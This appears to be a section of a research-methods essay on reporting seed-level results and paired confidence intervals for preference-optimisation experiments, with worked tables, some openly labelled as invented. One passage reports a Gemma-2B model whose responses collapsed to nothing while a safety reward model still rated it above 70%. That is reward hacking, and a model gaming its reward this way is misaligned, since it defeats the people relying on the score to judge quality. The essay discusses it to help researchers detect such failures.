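Cho and colleagues set a good example by listing the score for every seed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with two methods, using the same three seeds for each. One method was SimPO, a version of DPO that needs no reference model. The other was a new method called GAPO, which gives less weight to preference pairs whose ordering weakens sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions, adjusted for response length.

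| Seed | SimPO | GAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.44 | 33.89 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 30.88 | 34.34 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 33.01 | 35.30 | 2.29 |
| Average | 31.44 | 34.51 | 3.07 |
| 42, used during development | 32.10 | 35.70 | 3.60 |

Anyone can calculate the paired interval because the individual scores are available. The mean gain has a standard error of 0.39, so the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 4.7 points. A reader with only the averages and standard deviations would have to treat the methods as independent and would get a wider interval, from 0.6 to 5.6 points.

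Reporting the development seed separately is also good practice. The paper's main results use seed 42, where GAPO did better than on any of the three new seeds. Its lead shrinks slightly on the new seeds, from 3.6 to 3.1 points, as we would expect if the choice of settings benefited a little from chance.

The repeated runs also help readers interpret the single ones. Cho and colleagues tried four sizes for the small change in parameters and got unadjusted win rates of 37.9%, 38.7%, 37.3% and 37.0%. GAPO's unadjusted win rate had a standard deviation of 0.48 percentage points over the three new seeds, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The chosen size's lead of 0.8 points over the next best could easily be due to chance.

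However, these seeds only test how much the results vary with randomness in training. Both methods learned from the UltraFeedback preference data, and nothing in the description suggests that the pairs changed with the seed. The interval therefore doesn't cover how the results would vary with a different sample of preferences.

Oh and colleagues also ran three seeds, and the variation between seeds made a gap of about 19 points convincing in one experiment but not in another. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a Qwen3-1.7B model had a win rate of 85.1% with randomly chosen pairs and 66.4% with selected pairs. The standard deviations were only 1.2 and 1.0 points, so the gap of 18.7 points is about 21 standard errors. On UltraFeedback, with the Skywork reward model as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 42.6% with random pairs and 61.5% with selected pairs. The standard deviations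 were 22.4 and 7.0 points, so the gap of 18.9 points is only 1.4 standard errors.

Three seeds were enough in the first case because training was stable and the effect was large. A fixed rule such as "always use three seeds" would require the same number for both results. Neither result establishes what would happen with a different sample of prompts.

Mohsin and colleagues' error bars are harder to use. Their method trains a model to choose between reasoning strategies, using graded scores instead of yes-or-no preferences. The error bars on their plot of win rate during training "indicate variability across evaluation batches and runs". Because these bars combine noise from the test questions with noise from training, they don't show whether the method would win again after retraining.

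Pooling can also make a result look too precise, just as treating several seeds on one split as independent does. It would be better to average the batches for each trained model, show those averages, and report the uncertainty from the test questions separately.

### A report that others can check

The details missing from these papers would take up little space. The next two tables give a complete report for the invented five-split example. The scores for each arm are also invented, and they match the example's paired differences. The first table could go in an appendix or a supplementary file.

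| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Split procedure | 70,000 pairs after filtering and removing duplicates; whole conversations drawn at random until 30% of the pairs are labelled |
| Split seeds | 101 to 105, chosen before the first run, with no others tried |
| What changed between runs | Within a split, the training seeds of the teacher and both students; between splits, the labelled and unlabelled pairs as well |
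| What stayed fixed | Test prompts, training settings and gold reward model |
| Number of runs | Five splits with two training seeds each, so ten runs per arm, as planned |
| Paired differences, teacher minus human | Split averages of 2.5, 0.0, 3.5, 1.5 and −1.0 GRA points; overall average 1.3 |
| Interval and its unit | 95% t interval from −0.96 to 3.56, with the split as the unit ($n = 5$); −1.4 to 4.0 with test-sampling noise added |
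| Planned test | Non-inferiority with a margin of 2 points; the lower end of the 90% interval is −0.44, or −0.74 with test-sampling noise, so the claim holds |
| Failed runs | One hardware crash on split 104, rerun with the same seeds; no completed run left out |
| Saved files | Lists of labelled and unlabelled pairs for every split, the score for every test prompt, the settings and the code version |

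The second table lists every run's GRA. Both arms use the same split and the same training seed in each row.

| Split seed | Training seed | Teacher labels | Human labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 69.1 | 66.1 | 3.0 |
| 101 | 2 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 2.0 |
| 102 | 3 | 66.9 | 67.4 | −0.5 |
| 102 | 4 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 0.5 |
| 103 | 5 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 4.0 |
| 103 | 6 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 3.0 |
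| 104 | 7 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 1.0 |
| 104 | 8 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 2.0 |
| 105 | 9 | 66.7 | 68.2 | −1.5 |
| 105 | 10 | 67.0 | 67.5 | −0.5 |

If there is room for only one of the two tables, the table of scores is more useful, because readers can calculate the averages, differences and intervals from it. They can also see that the human-label student's score varies more between splits than the teacher-label student's, which the average difference doesn't show. In the main text, one sentence is enough: "Teacher labels scored 1.3 GRA points higher on average (95% t interval −0.96 to 3.56; five random splits, two training seeds each)."

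Researchers need to set a rule for reporting failed runs in advance. They can rerun a job that stopped because of a hardware fault, since the fault has nothing to do with the method. But a run whose training collapsed should stay in the average, because anyone who uses the method could experience a collapse.

A collapsed run can still score well. Oh and colleagues trained a Gemma-2B model with a reward model meant to measure safety. The Gemma model's average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. Its win rate according to the reward model was still above 70%. Recording response length or the score on an unrelated benchmark would help detect this kind of collapse.

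Averages can also hide such failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on randomly chosen harmlessness pairs with the same reward model, accuracy on general benchmarks changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points over three seeds. One collapsed run could produce these figures, as with the Llama-3.2-3B win rates discussed earlier, and listing the score for each seed would show whether it did.

A team that can do only one run can use the same template. It would enter one split and one training seed, give an interval for the test prompts if it has per-prompt scores, and state that it did not measure variation between splits. Saving the list of labelled pairs still helps, because another team could then add new splits without repeating the first.

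The most important entry missing for Tao and Li's five redraws is the list of scores. With five scores for each arm, matched by split, readers could calculate the paired interval and see how often the teacher's labels won, without training any more models.
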